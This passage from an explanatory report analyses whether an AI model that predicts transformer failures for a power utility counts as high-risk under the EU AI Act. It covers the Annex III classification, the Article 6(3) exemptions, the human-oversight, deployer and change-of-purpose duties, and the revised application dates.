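The case against classifying the model as high-risk is somewhat stronger. Every scheduled check takes place whatever the model predicts, and the relays take no input from it, so if the model misses a failure, the utility still has the protection it had before it bought the model. This is very close to the pipeline example. The model is probably not high-risk when planners use it to order early inspections, as long as the supplier's own documents describe the same use.

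A second use in the transformer statement is harder to classify. After the model flags a transformer and an engineer reviews the flag, a control-room operator may lower the load. This is a decision about load distribution, which the high-risk grid example explicitly mentions, but operators also switch loads when they receive an outage warning. Deleting this use would give the supplier legal certainty, but that seems too little reason for the utility to lose a simple precaution for a suspect transformer. It would be better for the supplier to document the independent protection that remains if the model is wrong, and to ask the Commission's AI Act service desk or the national authority about the classification before selling the model for this use.

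The answer would probably change if the supplier offered the model as a replacement for oil tests, because the model would then be the main means of detecting decay, with one fewer safeguard behind it. The answer would also change if the supplier sold the model as a reason to leave out a second fire wall, since its purpose would then be to reduce a risk to people.

The legal high-risk class does not match the engineering distinction between advice and control. The learned fan controller for one transformer acts without human approval, but it may well fall outside the class because its purpose is to save electricity and an independent thermal relay limits the temperature. A grid anomaly detector can be high-risk even if it never operates a switch. A utility should not take "not high-risk" as evidence that a model can safely run equipment.

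### Why a human decision is not enough

According to the draft, human involvement "has no effect on the classification" under Annex III, which depends on a system's purpose and area of use. Having a person make the final decision therefore does not keep a system out of the high-risk class, though many suppliers would like to argue that it does.

The EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Taking a system out of the high-risk class because it has a human reviewer would undermine this requirement. The supplier would no longer have a duty to make the review effective, and the system would stay out of the class even if the planner reviewing it approved every flag without reading it.

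Human involvement can matter indirectly, through an exemption in Article 6(3). A provider may exempt an Annex III system if its task is one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
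- a preparatory task for an assessment

The Commission interprets all four narrowly. Sorting documents into folders is procedural, but scoring or ranking them is not. A preparatory output has to be general background, such as a reference to the relevant rules. If the system produces a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case, its role is decisive under the draft.

The transformer model scores each unit and flags some, so this exemption would probably not help if the model were a safety component, although the similar wording in Montana's law might. McCann FitzGerald expects the European exemption to be of limited use for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than a minor task. A provider that relies on the exemption must document the assessment beforehand and register the system.

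Dividing a system into modules does not avoid high-risk classification either. If several AI systems, including AI agents that coordinate their actions, together serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission treats them as one system. A supplier could not put anomaly detection in one module and the recommendation in another, then claim that the first was merely preparatory.

### What high-risk status requires

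The provider of a high-risk system must have a risk management process, technical documentation and automatic logs, among other things. For critical infrastructure under Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. Three articles most directly affect how people use the output.

Article 13 requires instructions for use that give the intended purpose, the tested accuracy, specifications for input data where appropriate, and the known circumstances of use or foreseeable misuse that may create risks. Much of the transformer statement could go straight into these instructions, including the operating envelope, the 80% detection rate and the warning about postponed inspections. Article 13 does not name a prediction horizon or a minimum lead time, but a supplier could hardly explain a 30-day model without them.

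Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. This is a modest requirement. In Skitka's experiments, training about the bias did not reduce omission errors, so a provider that only adds a paragraph about bias to its manual should not expect it to help much.

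Article 26 covers deployers, in this case the utility. The utility would have to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would have to keep any input data it controls relevant and sufficiently representative. It would also have to monitor the system, suspend its use if the system presented a risk, and report serious incidents.

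The utility would also have to keep any logs it controls for at least six months. That minimum is too short for judging the transformer model, since the fleet has only about two failures in that time. Under the transformer statement, planners keep every list, which is a better rule for rare events.

### When someone else becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A company that buys a low-risk system and uses it for a high-risk purpose therefore cannot leave the supplier responsible.

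Suppose the supplier sells the transformer model for early inspections only. Two years later, the asset manager decides that unflagged transformers can go without oil tests, so the model becomes the main means of detecting decay. This changes the model's purpose, even though the software is the same. If the new purpose makes the model high-risk, the utility becomes its provider and has to produce the risk analysis, technical documentation and conformity assessment for a model it did not build.

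The line between misuse and a change of purpose is less clear. A planner who skips one test on a busy day has misused the model. A written, management-approved policy of skipping the test looks much more like a new purpose, and a habit that managers know about and tolerate falls somewhere in between. The Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25. Until they appear, a utility can at least clarify its own position by prohibiting the practice in its intended-use statement and recording how it responds to breaches.

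The new provider will need the original provider's help. Legal 500 reports that the Digital Omnibus specifies the information, technical access and assistance that the original provider must give, and that breaching these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Under the Act's original wording, however, a supplier does not have to hand over its documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A utility that may later want credit for the model should therefore negotiate access to the test records before signing the contract.

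### Which dates apply

The duties for Annex III systems, including critical infrastructure, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for products under Annex I apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Lawmakers postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were late, but the new dates do not depend on the standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

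The date for the narrower definition of a safety component is less certain. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives 2 August 2028. If that date also holds for Annex III, the older definition, with its separate test for dangerous failures, would apply to infrastructure for the first eight months. The transformer model would probably still fall outside that definition, because inspections and relays would continue if the model failed.

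Systems already in service before the relevant date are subject to the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The invented statement for model version 2.4 covers 1 January to 31 December 2027, so the Annex III duties begin in its last month. Even if the model were high-risk, version 2.4 could stay in service without meeting those duties. Retraining the same design on another year of records is arguably not a significant change. Adding an output that sets the load on a transformer almost certainly would be, and the supplier would need to prepare the documentation before releasing that version.
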